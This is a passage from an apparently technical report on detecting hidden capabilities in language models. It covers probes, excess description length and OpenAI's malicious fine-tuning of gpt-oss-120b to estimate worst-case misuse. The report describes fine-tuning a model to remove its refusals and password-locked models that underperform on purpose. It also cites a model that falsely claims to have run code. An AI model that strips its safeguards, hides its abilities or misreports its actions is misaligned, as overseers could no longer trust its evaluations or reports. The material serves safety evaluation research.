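Researchers can also look for knowledge in a model's internal activity by training a probe, a small classifier that uses this activity to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. A probe can succeed because the model has encoded the information or because the probe has learned the task from its own training examples. Fine-tuning has a similar problem, since the model may learn something new from the fine-tuning examples.

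Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the internal activity of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe had to memorize them. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

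| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A linear probe only weighs and adds its inputs, while hidden layers let a probe learn more complicated rules. All three probes did about equally well on the real task, but the large one could have done nearly as well by memorizing, so its result is the weakest evidence that ELMo had encoded parts of speech.

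Memorizing worked because most of the test words also appeared in the training data. The held-out-facts test prevents this by putting different facts in T and V, but it still needs a control for test habits.

Later work showed that a badly chosen control can mislead. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) supports using controls but argues that random labels make the task unnatural. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74% of the random labels right, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study. Other experiments in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore suggests that a high score on random labels may not come from the probe alone, since the model's own activity may make the labels easier to learn. Similarly,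 an untaught model might improve because it knows something related to the missing facts, not just because it has learned how to take the test.

Controls also vary by chance. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its results with two kinds of random control and finds that the two kinds differ more in spread than in average. An evaluator who uses an untaught model as a control should train it several times, because the gain to be subtracted could be unusually large or small in any single run.

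### Facts a model knows but doesn't state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probe in *Inside-Out* to test whether models know more facts than their answers show. They asked each of three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, books' authors, products' manufacturers and musicians' record labels. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They measured knowledge by pairing each correct answer with each wrong one and counting how often a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher.

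Some of the scoring methods used only the model's outputs, such as the probability it gave to an answer or to the claim that the answer was correct. The remaining method was a linear probe. On average, the probe's result was 40% higher than the best result from the outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. But the probe ranked both "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" above every BMW answer.

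For 9% of the questions, the model never gave the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above all the wrong ones. Li and Liu's check would miss such facts because it looks for successful behaviour among many samples, and RL would have no correct answers to reinforce. A multiple-choice question might reveal these facts, because it shows the model the right answer. Consistent with this, asking a model whether a proposed answer was correct worked better in every comparison than using the model's probability of generating that answer.

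To keep the probe from learning the test facts, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 separate questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also checked that a person named in a training question was not the answer to a test question, since learning that Ann is married to Bob would reveal the answer to "Who is Bob married to?"

They also tried to prevent the probe from learning only which answers the model found likely. They trained it mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing a correct and an incorrect answer that the model itself had given to each. These precautions make stored knowledge the most plausible explanation, although the probe might still have learned some general sign of a plausible answer. Applying the same procedure to a model that had never seen the facts would test that possibility.

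Probes can also miss information. Deeb and Roger note that probes did poorly on models unlearned with RMU, even though prompts could still recover some of the knowledge. A probe reads only the activations that a question produces, and the weights may hold facts that don't appear in them.

### Limits of the held-out-facts test

Facts that look independent may in fact be related. The first version of Deeb and Roger's paper reported that training on T recovered the invented birthdays after all three unlearning methods. A reviewer asked about duplicate names, and the researchers found that a few people in the data shared a name but had different birthdays. After they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods.

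Preventing overlap can also remove most of a test's questions. Deeb and Roger used software to compare the meanings of the WMDP questions, and checked by hand some of the pairs that narrowly passed this check. Only 785 of 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions remained. Most of the removed questions were not really duplicates, and the remaining ones may not represent the original test well.

The model may still have the facts even if accuracy on V doesn't rise, because the learning rate may have been wrong or the training too short. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates in their main experiments. They had to search more widely to recover knowledge from a model that other researchers had protected with RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. They also expect their test to fail if a model stores each fact in a different part of its weights, because learning to recall the facts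 in T then wouldn't help it recall those in V.

Evaluators can check for poor training by running the same procedure on a model that they know contains hidden facts, such as the one whose layers Deeb and Roger trained separately. If the procedure recovers those facts, then failing to recover facts from the model under evaluation is stronger evidence that they are absent. It isn't proof, because facts in the model under evaluation may be hidden in a different way, just as a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for other reasons.

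Skills are harder to test because an evaluator can't divide them into independent pieces. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example. Two programming problems may have different solutions but require the same method, so practice on one can teach a model to solve the other. Similarly, a model trained on fifty failed virology experiments might do better at troubleshooting the fifty-first because it already knew how to find the fault, or because the first fifty taught it how. Comparing it with an untaught model doesn't solve this problem, because the untaught model could learn the skill from the same fifty examples. Subtracting the untaught model's gain would then remove the effect of learning the skill along with that of test habits. The remaining difference could understate how much skill the training had brought out in the evaluated model.

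## Measuring how much information the training supplied

Because a skill can't be split into independent facts, evaluators need another way to tell whether training taught it or brought it out. They can compare the improvement with the amount of information in the training data. If a few examples produce a large gain, they probably didn't contain the whole skill, and the model must have had most of it already.

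The same reasoning applies to facts. Suppose the virology model that went from 26 to 65 correct answers had trained on 400 four-choice questions. After correcting for guessing, it went from knowing roughly 1% of the answers to roughly 53%. Choosing one of four equally likely options takes two bits, so the 400 training answers contained at most 800 bits. If the test draws on 10,000 unrelated facts, learning another 52% of them from scratch would take about 10,400 bits, far more than the training answers contained. Most of the gain must then have come from knowledge the model already had or from patterns in the test. But if the test draws on only 300 facts, 312 bits would be enough, and the training could have supplied the whole gain.

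Researchers had already used the speed of learning to detect abilities that a model seemed to have lost. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, trained small models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They then trained these models to write twists again, alongside a control model that had never seen any. Two of the fine-tuned models began this retraining at the same level as the control:

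| Share of stories with a twist | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model 1 | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned model 2 | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control model | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The speed of improvement shows which models had written twists before, which the scores at the start and end would not show. Almost all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests samples of only 16 stories. But the researchers also measured how well the models predicted stories with twists, and the fine-tuned models improved much faster on this too.

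In a simpler experiment, models that could count the letter "a" in a string learned to count "b" from examples that always had one more "b" than "a". Some seem to have kept counting "a" and added one. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the original ability. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around what a model can already do. The models were very small and the tasks artificial, and higher learning rates sometimes changed the models more deeply.

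### Loss as a code length

Counting steps or examples is a crude way to measure information, since one example may contain a single letter and another a page of working. A more exact measure is based on the loss, the quantity that training reduces. If a model gives the right answer a probability p, its loss on that answer is −log₂ p. This is also the number of bits needed to send the answer to someone who has the same model, using the most efficient code for the model's predictions. Sending the answer takes 2 bits if the model gives each of four options a probability of 25%, but only 0.2 bits if it gives the right option 87%.

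Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* to measure what a model learns from fine-tuning. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed exactly how to train it. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob. They both train their models on it, so the copies stay identical, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the next answer. As the models improve, the answers take fewer bits to send.

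After n examples, Alice has sent

D = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

bits, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it. This total is the prequential description length ("prequential" is short for "predictive sequential"). Bob now has all the answers, so he can repeat any further passes through the data himself and end up with exactly the same fine-tuned model as Alice.

Not all of this information helps with new questions. If the fine-tuned model has an average loss of ℓ_test on held-out questions, it would still need that many bits for each new answer. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts this remaining cost:

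EDL = D − n × ℓ_test

To calculate EDL, an evaluator subtracts the finished model's test loss from the loss on each training example and adds up the differences. The training losses are recorded during the first pass through the data, and the test loss comes from one test at the end.

EDL is zero or more on average as long as training doesn't make the model worse at new questions on average. Training for too long can break this condition, as in the 2024 experiments by Gekhman and colleagues.

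### Two runs with the same start and end

Suppose two models start with a loss of 2.0 bits per answer and finish at 0.2. One trains on four examples, and its losses just before each update are 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These add up to 3.0 bits. Subtracting 4 × 0.2 leaves an EDL of 2.2 bits.

The other model trains on 1,000 examples, and its loss falls evenly from 2.0 to 0.2. Its average loss is 1.1, so D is 1,100 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.2 leaves an EDL of about 900 bits, roughly 400 times that of the first model. An evaluator who saw only the default and final scores could not tell the two models apart.

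The size of the training set does not fully explain the difference. If the four-example model trained on another 996 examples and its loss stayed at 0.2, its EDL would still be 2.2 bits. Dividing EDL by the total fall in loss, 1.8 bits, gives a rough estimate of how many examples each model needed to learn the task. The result is 1.2 for the four-example model and 500 for the other.

2.2 bits is enough information to pick one of four or five equally likely possibilities. That might be enough to select which of its existing abilities a model uses, but not to teach it how to troubleshoot a failed experiment. So if the model trained on four examples can troubleshoot one, it almost certainly could before fine-tuning.

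### What EDL counts

Donoway and colleagues use simplified cases to show what EDL measures. In one, the training answers are random, so they can't help with new questions. A model that guesses evenly among four options has a loss of 2 bits per example, or 2,000 bits over 1,000 examples. Its test loss is also 2 bits per example, so EDL is 2,000 − 2,000 = 0. The model might memorize all 1,000 answers on later passes, but its test loss would not fall.

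The calculation is the same for unrelated real facts. In the held-out-facts test, learning the birthdays in the training set doesn't help the model with those in the test set, so the birthdays it learned add nothing to EDL. A low EDL therefore shows only that the model learned little that helps with other questions of the same kind, and the model may still have learned dangerous facts.

A few examples can be enough if the model only has to choose among things it can already do. Suppose it might apply any of 64 rules, all equally likely, and each training question divides the remaining rules evenly among four answers. The first answer leaves 16 rules, the second leaves 4, and the third leaves only the right one. Each answer supplies 2 bits, so the model receives the 6 bits needed to pick one rule out of 64. It then gets every question right, which saves 2 bits per question, or 2,000 bits on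 1,000 new questions.

One unexpected answer can be even more informative. If 63 of the rules give the answer "no" to a question and one gives "yes", a "yes" supplies 6 bits of information and identifies the rule. Donoway and colleagues give the example of asking a model "What is 2 + 2?" Both "4" and "a simple addition problem" are correct, and one training example can show the model which kind of answer the task requires without having to teach it addition.

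However, the rule that training selects may not be the ability the evaluator cares about. The shortcut that works on WMDP-Bio, "choose the longest option", is so simple that a model could probably learn it from a few bits. The evaluator might correctly conclude that the model already had the ability behind the gain, but that ability would be comparing lengths rather than knowing biology.

Learning many separate facts takes much more information. Suppose the questions draw at random on K unrelated facts, the model learns each fact the first time it sees it, and knowing a fact lowers the loss by Δ bits. After n examples, the share of facts the model hasn't seen is about e^(−n/K). Each fact it has seen cost Δ extra bits once, which adds up to KΔ(1 − e^(−n/K)). Its test loss is still Δe^(−n/K) above the minimum. Subtracting n times this amount gives

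EDL ≈ Δ[K(1 − e^(−n/K)) − n e^(−n/K)]

The table uses 1,000 facts, with a loss of 2.0 bits on unknown facts and 0.2 on known ones, so Δ is 1.8.

| Training examples | Facts seen | Final test loss | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.83 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 39% | 1.29 | 162 | 0.32 |
| 1,790 | 83% | 0.50 | 962 | 0.54 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.21 | 1,727 | 0.35 |

With few examples, EDL per example is low because the trained model is barely better than the original. It rises until the training examples have covered about 83% of the facts, then falls because most new examples repeat facts the model has already learned. In elicitation, EDL per example falls from the start because the first few examples supply nearly all the useful information.

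Donoway and colleagues propose using this difference to distinguish teaching from elicitation. An evaluator would have to train the model on training sets of several sizes, including small ones. If the smallest set already covered most of the facts, EDL per example would only fall as the sets grew, and teaching could look like elicitation.

The format of the answers can cause the same mistake. Suppose a model usually begins its reply with a sentence and has only a one-in-eight chance of starting with a letter. This adds 3 bits to its loss on each four-choice question. Over the first ten examples, it learns to reply with a letter, and the extra loss falls evenly to zero. Meanwhile, it learns the subject slowly, as in the earlier 1,000-example run. EDL per example would be about 1.7 bits for a run of 10 examples, 0.26 for a run of 100 and 0.92 for a run of 1,000. An evaluator who stopped at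 100 would see the figure falling and might conclude that the model already knew the subject, when it had mostly learned to answer with a letter.

To avoid this, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the model the format beforehand. On a multiple-choice test, an evaluator could compare only the probabilities of the four answer letters.

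### Experiments with limited information

The companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance. Its experiments covered several model families and tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to recover a large part of a model's best performance. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to unlock a password-locked model.

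The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Donoway and colleagues taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, before fine-tuning it on a task that used the skill. They report that this reduced the information the model needed to learn the task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. EDL per example also fell from the start, rather than rising first, as it did without this preparation. The task's difficulty can't explain the change, since the final task was the same.

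As a check, the researchers shuffled the training answers so they no longer matched the questions, and EDL fell almost to zero. Wrong answers can still improve a model's performance. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, researchers put a few examples with random labels in the prompt, which recovered 53% to 93% of the improvement from many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so these gains must have come from something else, such as seeing the format or the kind of question.

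*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports a limit of about 61% with random labels and 68% with correct ones on a task based on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The last 7 points depended on correct labels, but those labels may only have clarified the task rather than taught the model any mathematics.

Another way to limit what training can teach is to let it change only a few of the model's parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper led by Donoway, reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The results were similar across tasks and model sizes, including for models that reason before answering.

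*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that the weights LoRA adds, called an adapter, stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. If randomly chosen parameters store about as much, 100 of them could hold at most 340 bits, enough for the answers to 170 four-choice questions at 2 bits each, while 10,000 could hold the answers to as many as 17,000. Recovering half the gap with 100 parameters is therefore much better evidence of elicitation than recovering 95% of it with 10,000, which could store far more newly taught information.

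In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used even less, training just 13 parameters (208 bits in total) to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. RL raised its score from 76% to 91%, while SFT raised it to only 83%. The solutions to the 7,500 training problems could not fit into 208 bits, so RL must have mainly changed how the model used abilities it already had.

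Some of the improvement may have had little to do with mathematics. The same paper also reports a GSM8K score of 88% for the untrained model, taken from an earlier study with a different set-up. If a change of set-up can add 12 points, much of the 15-point gain from RL could have come from the format or the prompt.

Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT did worse because it trains the model to reproduce every detail of a written solution, including many that don't affect whether the solution is correct. In RL, a reward for a right or wrong answer contains at most one bit per attempt, all of it about whether the attempt succeeded. To match RL, SFT had to change 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters. An evaluator who used only SFT might therefore think a model had to learn a great deal to gain a skill that RL could have brought out with very little information.

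### Interpreting high and low values

Even within SFT, EDL depends on how the evaluator trains the model. Training software usually updates the weights only after each batch of examples. If the four examples in the earlier run formed a single batch, the model would have a loss of 2.0 on each. EDL would then be 8.0 − 0.8 = 7.2 bits instead of 2.2, even if the model finished at the same test loss.

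The learning rate can have a much larger effect. Suppose the rate is so low that the loss stays near 2.0 throughout the first pass over 1,000 examples, and it takes many more passes to bring the test loss down to 0.2. EDL would be almost 1,800 bits, even if a better run could have brought out the same ability with an EDL of 2.2 bits. A high EDL may therefore mean that the model learned something new or that the training was inefficient. Donoway and colleagues advise using the same training method when comparing models or tasks. They haven't yet extended EDL to RL.

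A low EDL with a large gain is better evidence, because inefficient training doesn't make EDL look too low in this way. But EDL leaves out some of the information that goes into a training run. Bob already has the training questions, so EDL doesn't count anything the model learns from their wording. For example, a question might ask which enzyme, discovered by Temin and Baltimore in 1970, copies RNA into DNA. Only the enzyme's name would count towards EDL, although the model could also learn from the question who discovered the enzyme, when, and what it does.

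Choosing the training method can also add information. An evaluator who tries 20 methods and keeps the best can add up to 4.3 bits. This hardly matters next to 900 bits, but it is more than the 2.2 bits in the four-example run.

No particular value of EDL marks the boundary between elicitation and teaching. Donoway and colleagues report that LoRA starts to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter for elicitation, and at more than 1 bit for teaching. They have no theoretical explanation for these values, which describe when an adapter becomes too small rather than how to classify a single run. Li and Liu's boundary between elicitation and creation isn't fixed either, because it depends on the budgets one chooses.

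*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons instead of a fixed boundary. The researchers look for what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. One of their models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but only in response to unusual prompts. When they fine-tuned it on examples of this behaviour, training only 5% of a LoRA adapter's parameters produced 64% of the level produced by training the whole adapter. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that no prompt had caused in an extensive search.

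Training the whole adapter did not separate the three behaviours, nor did training too little of it. The best fraction also varied. In smaller models with deliberately hidden behaviours, the contrast was usually clearest when the researchers trained 3% to 10% of the parameters, but one behaviour, leaving tasks unfinished, required 10% to 50% for the clearest contrast. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often their method gives false positives or misses a hidden behaviour. An evaluator using either this method or EDL to look for a dangerous capability would need similar comparisons with models or tasks where the answer is already known.

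Many real runs will involve both elicitation and teaching. Suppose a model's loss drops from 2.0 to 1.0 after two examples, then falls evenly from 1.0 to 0.2 over the next 1,000. EDL would be a little over 400 bits, which suggests teaching, but more than half of the improvement came from the first two examples. The evaluator would need to look at the whole loss curve to see this.

EDL is also an average over all the questions, so it can hide changes that affect only a few of them. If 1% of a biology test concerns a dangerous technique, and training lowers the loss on those questions by 1.8 bits, the average loss falls by only 0.018 bits. An evaluator concerned about that technique should measure it separately.

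A low EDL doesn't mean that training brought out everything the model could do. Suppose the four-example run had gone less well, with losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8 and a final test loss of 0.8. EDL would be 4.6 − 3.2 = 1.4 bits, lower than the 2.2 bits of the better run. If training had failed completely, EDL would be zero. So when a large gain comes with a low EDL, and the evaluator has ruled out shortcuts such as choosing the longest option, the fine-tuned score is probably a lower bound on latent capability, and the original model may be able to do more.

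## The gpt-oss case: fine-tuning a model to estimate its worst misuse

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. Because OpenAI couldn't withdraw the model once it was out, its researchers made copies as dangerous as they could and tested them before the release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. It reports biology scores after each stage, so readers can separate the effects of removing refusals, adding a web browser and training the model in biology.

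### The question and the assumed attacker

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI, defines a "High" level of capability for each risk it tracks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices enough extra help to create known biological threats. The original gpt-oss-120b was below High in every category. Wallace and colleagues asked whether an outsider could train it to reach High in biology or cybersecurity. They left out the third category, AI self-improvement, because the model was far from High there and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

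The imagined attacker understands machine learning, has good RL software, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. These assumptions specify the budget B, so the study's target is trainable capability, C(B).

This is a generous budget. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. Developing such a model costs much more than one training run, because developers also pay for data, staff and failed experiments. But someone with a seven-figure budget could give an existing model a great deal of further training.

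The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests stayed about the same. They then used RL, with OpenAI's own training software, to make one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They gave the biology version a web browser and trained it on public and in-house material, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by OpenAI's o3 model. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 security exercises.

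### Where the biology gains came from

OpenAI used four main biology tests. The tacit-knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about practical details that people usually learn from colleagues or by experience. Another test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA has questions about how to fix a mistake in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench has the same kind of questions about procedures that scientists have used themselves and that are not available online.

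The table gives the scores in percent. Each gpt-oss row after the first adds one change to the row above it.

| | Tacit knowledge | Long answers | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-120b | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Browser added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Biology training added | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
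| OpenAI o3, no refusals, with browser | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1, no browser | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2, no browser | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking, no browser | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Expert baseline | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Removing refusals had by far the largest effect. The original model scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused to answer them. Once it stopped refusing, but before any biology training, it scored 62.5%, so that gain is elicitation. The model rarely refused on the other tests, and removing refusals made little difference there. The four-point fall on ProtocolQA may be due to chance, since a score of about 25% on its 108 questions has a standard error of roughly four points.

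The browser added 8.4 points on tacit knowledge and 1 to 4 points on the other tests. Like any gain from a search tool, this counts towards C(B) but not towards latent capability.

If the model learned any biology, it probably did so in the last stage. Biology training added 4.6 points on the long answers, 2.6 on ProtocolQA and about a point or less on the other two tests. Some of this gain may be elicitation, such as practice in looking for mistakes in a protocol. Some may come from familiarity with the tests' style or subject matter. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped OpenAI create part of the training data as well as the tacit-knowledge and long-answer tests.

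Tests by SecureBio suggest that the biology training helped little beyond OpenAI's own questions. On three of these tests, which cover work with pathogens, methods in molecular biology, and knowledge that only a few specialists have, the model averaged 46.2% after training to remove refusals, 50.8% with the browser, and 50.1% after the biology training. Wallace and colleagues also attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. The final scores therefore probably exceed what the original weights could produce alone, but mostly because the model could search the web.

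The fully trained model scored about the same as o3 on tacit knowledge and long answers. On tacit knowledge, gpt-oss leads by one point in the paper's text, but o3 leads by one point in its figure. On the two protocol tests, o3 led by 11 and 6.5 points. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so these results supported the conclusion that gpt-oss was also below High.

Both models did far better than the experts on the long answers but worse on the protocol tests. On tacit knowledge, they scored below the experts' most common answer to each question (80%) but above an expert at the 80th percentile (63%).

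### The comparison with other open models

For open-weight releases, OpenAI puts extra emphasis on how much a model adds to what people can already download. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. After fine-tuning, it was generally the strongest open model they tested, but another open model came close on most benchmarks. The clearest exception was TroubleshootingBench, where even the original gpt-oss did significantly better than the other three open models.

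This comparison understates the other models because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune them for biology or give them the same tools, although an attacker could do both. To estimate the effect of browsing, the researchers tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1. It scored 43.1% on SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge, while R1 without a browser scored 26.7%. Giving the other models the same training and tools would probably have narrowed gpt-oss's lead, so the study more likely overestimated than underestimated what the release added.

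That makes the comparison a cautious way to judge whether gpt-oss adds risk, but it doesn't show that gpt-oss is safe. The result also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1 without fine-tuning. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually reach High even if none is a large step beyond the last, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

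### Why cybersecurity training changed so little

The security exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant exploits a weakness in a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. Wallace and colleagues trained the model mainly on high-school and university challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test. They used a separate set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and blocked websites that contained solutions.

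A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. By this measure, training raised the model's score on the professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. The *Model Card* reports that the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3. On five longer exercises that simulated attacks on whole networks, every model scored 0% without hints.

The two changes that had helped most in biology helped little on the security tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model didn't try to use its browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing produced helpful information in only 4%. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, which had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to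 work as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more practice on security tasks made little difference.

A small gain could mean that the model was already close to the most it could do, or that the training hadn't worked well. To check, the researchers tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a precursor of o3. They also had gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best one. None of the alternatives they tested gained more than four points, which makes it less likely that they missed an easy improvement. But the experiments used similar challenges and simple tools, and better software around the model might reduce problems such as poor time management.

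Repeated attempts could help more. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of open-source software for weaknesses might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed long before the last one. C(B) in cybersecurity therefore depends on the target as well as on the attacker's money and skill.

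### Why the researchers accepted teaching

Wallace and colleagues deliberately counted what the model got from the browser and what it learned during fine-tuning, because an attacker could use both. A measure of latent capability would have had to exclude these gains. For their decision, a model that learned dangerous biology during fine-tuning was as much a concern as one that already knew it, so they didn't need a held-out-facts test to tell the two apart.

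"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" also notes that collecting some of the training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, and treats this as a reason to regard the result as an upper bound on how much the model could help novices. That is reasonable for a novice who does the training alone. It is less reassuring if a skilled group trains the model and publishes the new weights, because novices could then use the fine-tuned model without that expertise.

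Infosecurity Magazine quotes Eric Wallace, the study's first author, as saying that the aim was to estimate a rough "upper bound" on possible harm. However, the *Model Card* states that the results on the professional security challenges "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better elicitation or supporting software could raise them substantially. The biology scores are also only lower bounds on C(B).

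### Why the scores may be too low

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were fairly small and left out some skills. The security data, for instance, covered cryptography well but contained no previously unknown weaknesses in real software. They used basic tools, although earlier studies had found that agents do better with software that tracks their progress and delegates parts of a task. They also did no further pretraining, for example on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

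This last omission may be the most important in biology, where many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge. OpenAI had removed hazardous material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from gpt-oss's original training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. RL on questions and protocols is a slow way to teach a model what the missing documents contained. An attacker who could find such material could probably have done a lot of pretraining on it within the assumed budget.

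Wallace and colleagues have some evidence that this would not bring quick gains. OpenAI's o4-mini performs about as well as gpt-oss on general tests, but OpenAI had not made the same cuts to its biology data. After both models were trained in the same way to stop refusing, o4-mini had no clear advantage in biology. This suggests that halving the biology datasets did little to weaken gpt-oss in biology. It is much weaker evidence about the documents that OpenAI removed completely, since a model that can learn a fact from half as many texts still can't learn it from none.

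Other experiments give mixed evidence about filtering training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted long training on scientific papers, but not fine-tuning combined with a relevant passage in the prompt. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) studied Evo 2, the model trained on genomes, and reports that attackers may be able to recover abilities its developers tried to prevent by filtering its data. A simple probe found useful information in the model's internal activity before any fine-tuning, so the filtering may never have removed those abilities. Evo 2 is very different from gpt-oss, but the result is a reason not to assume that filtering sets a firm limit.

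Wallace and colleagues tried taking the biology model's most common answer over several attempts, but this didn't improve its scores on tacit knowledge or troubleshooting.

The underestimate would have to be fairly large to change the comparison with experts. On ProtocolQA, the fine-tuned model scored 28.2% and the median expert 42%, a gap of about 14 points, which is more than five times what the biology training added. On TroubleshootingBench, the model fell nearly 11 points short of the expert baseline, about ten times what the training added. More training of the same kind seems unlikely to close these gaps. A different method might, but the study can't show how much it would add.

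### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They saw an early draft, details of the training data and results from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. OpenAI then ran gpt-oss experiments that took their advice into account. According to the *Model Card*, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR made 17 of these recommendations, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR's table lists eight as implemented, and METR considered one more partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven suggestions for better elicitation, but only two of the six for additional tests.

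Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests OpenAI was then using, so METR thought a model's score on ProtocolQA could be especially important in deciding whether it counted as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added the protocols with deliberate errors to the training data after METR asked for material closer to the test. This brought the training closer to what a determined attacker would do, but also made it more likely that part of any gain was specific to that kind of question.

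METR's main remaining complaint was about the High threshold. It had asked OpenAI to give clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat, and to explain the reasons for them. OpenAI replied that it makes a "holistic" judgment based on test results, likely threats, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it had chosen them.

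Without knowing the threshold for High, outsiders can't tell how much room for error the study had. The margin was wide if High required a model to match experts on ProtocolQA, but narrower if a somewhat better score than o3's would have been enough. The possible underestimation matters more in the second case.

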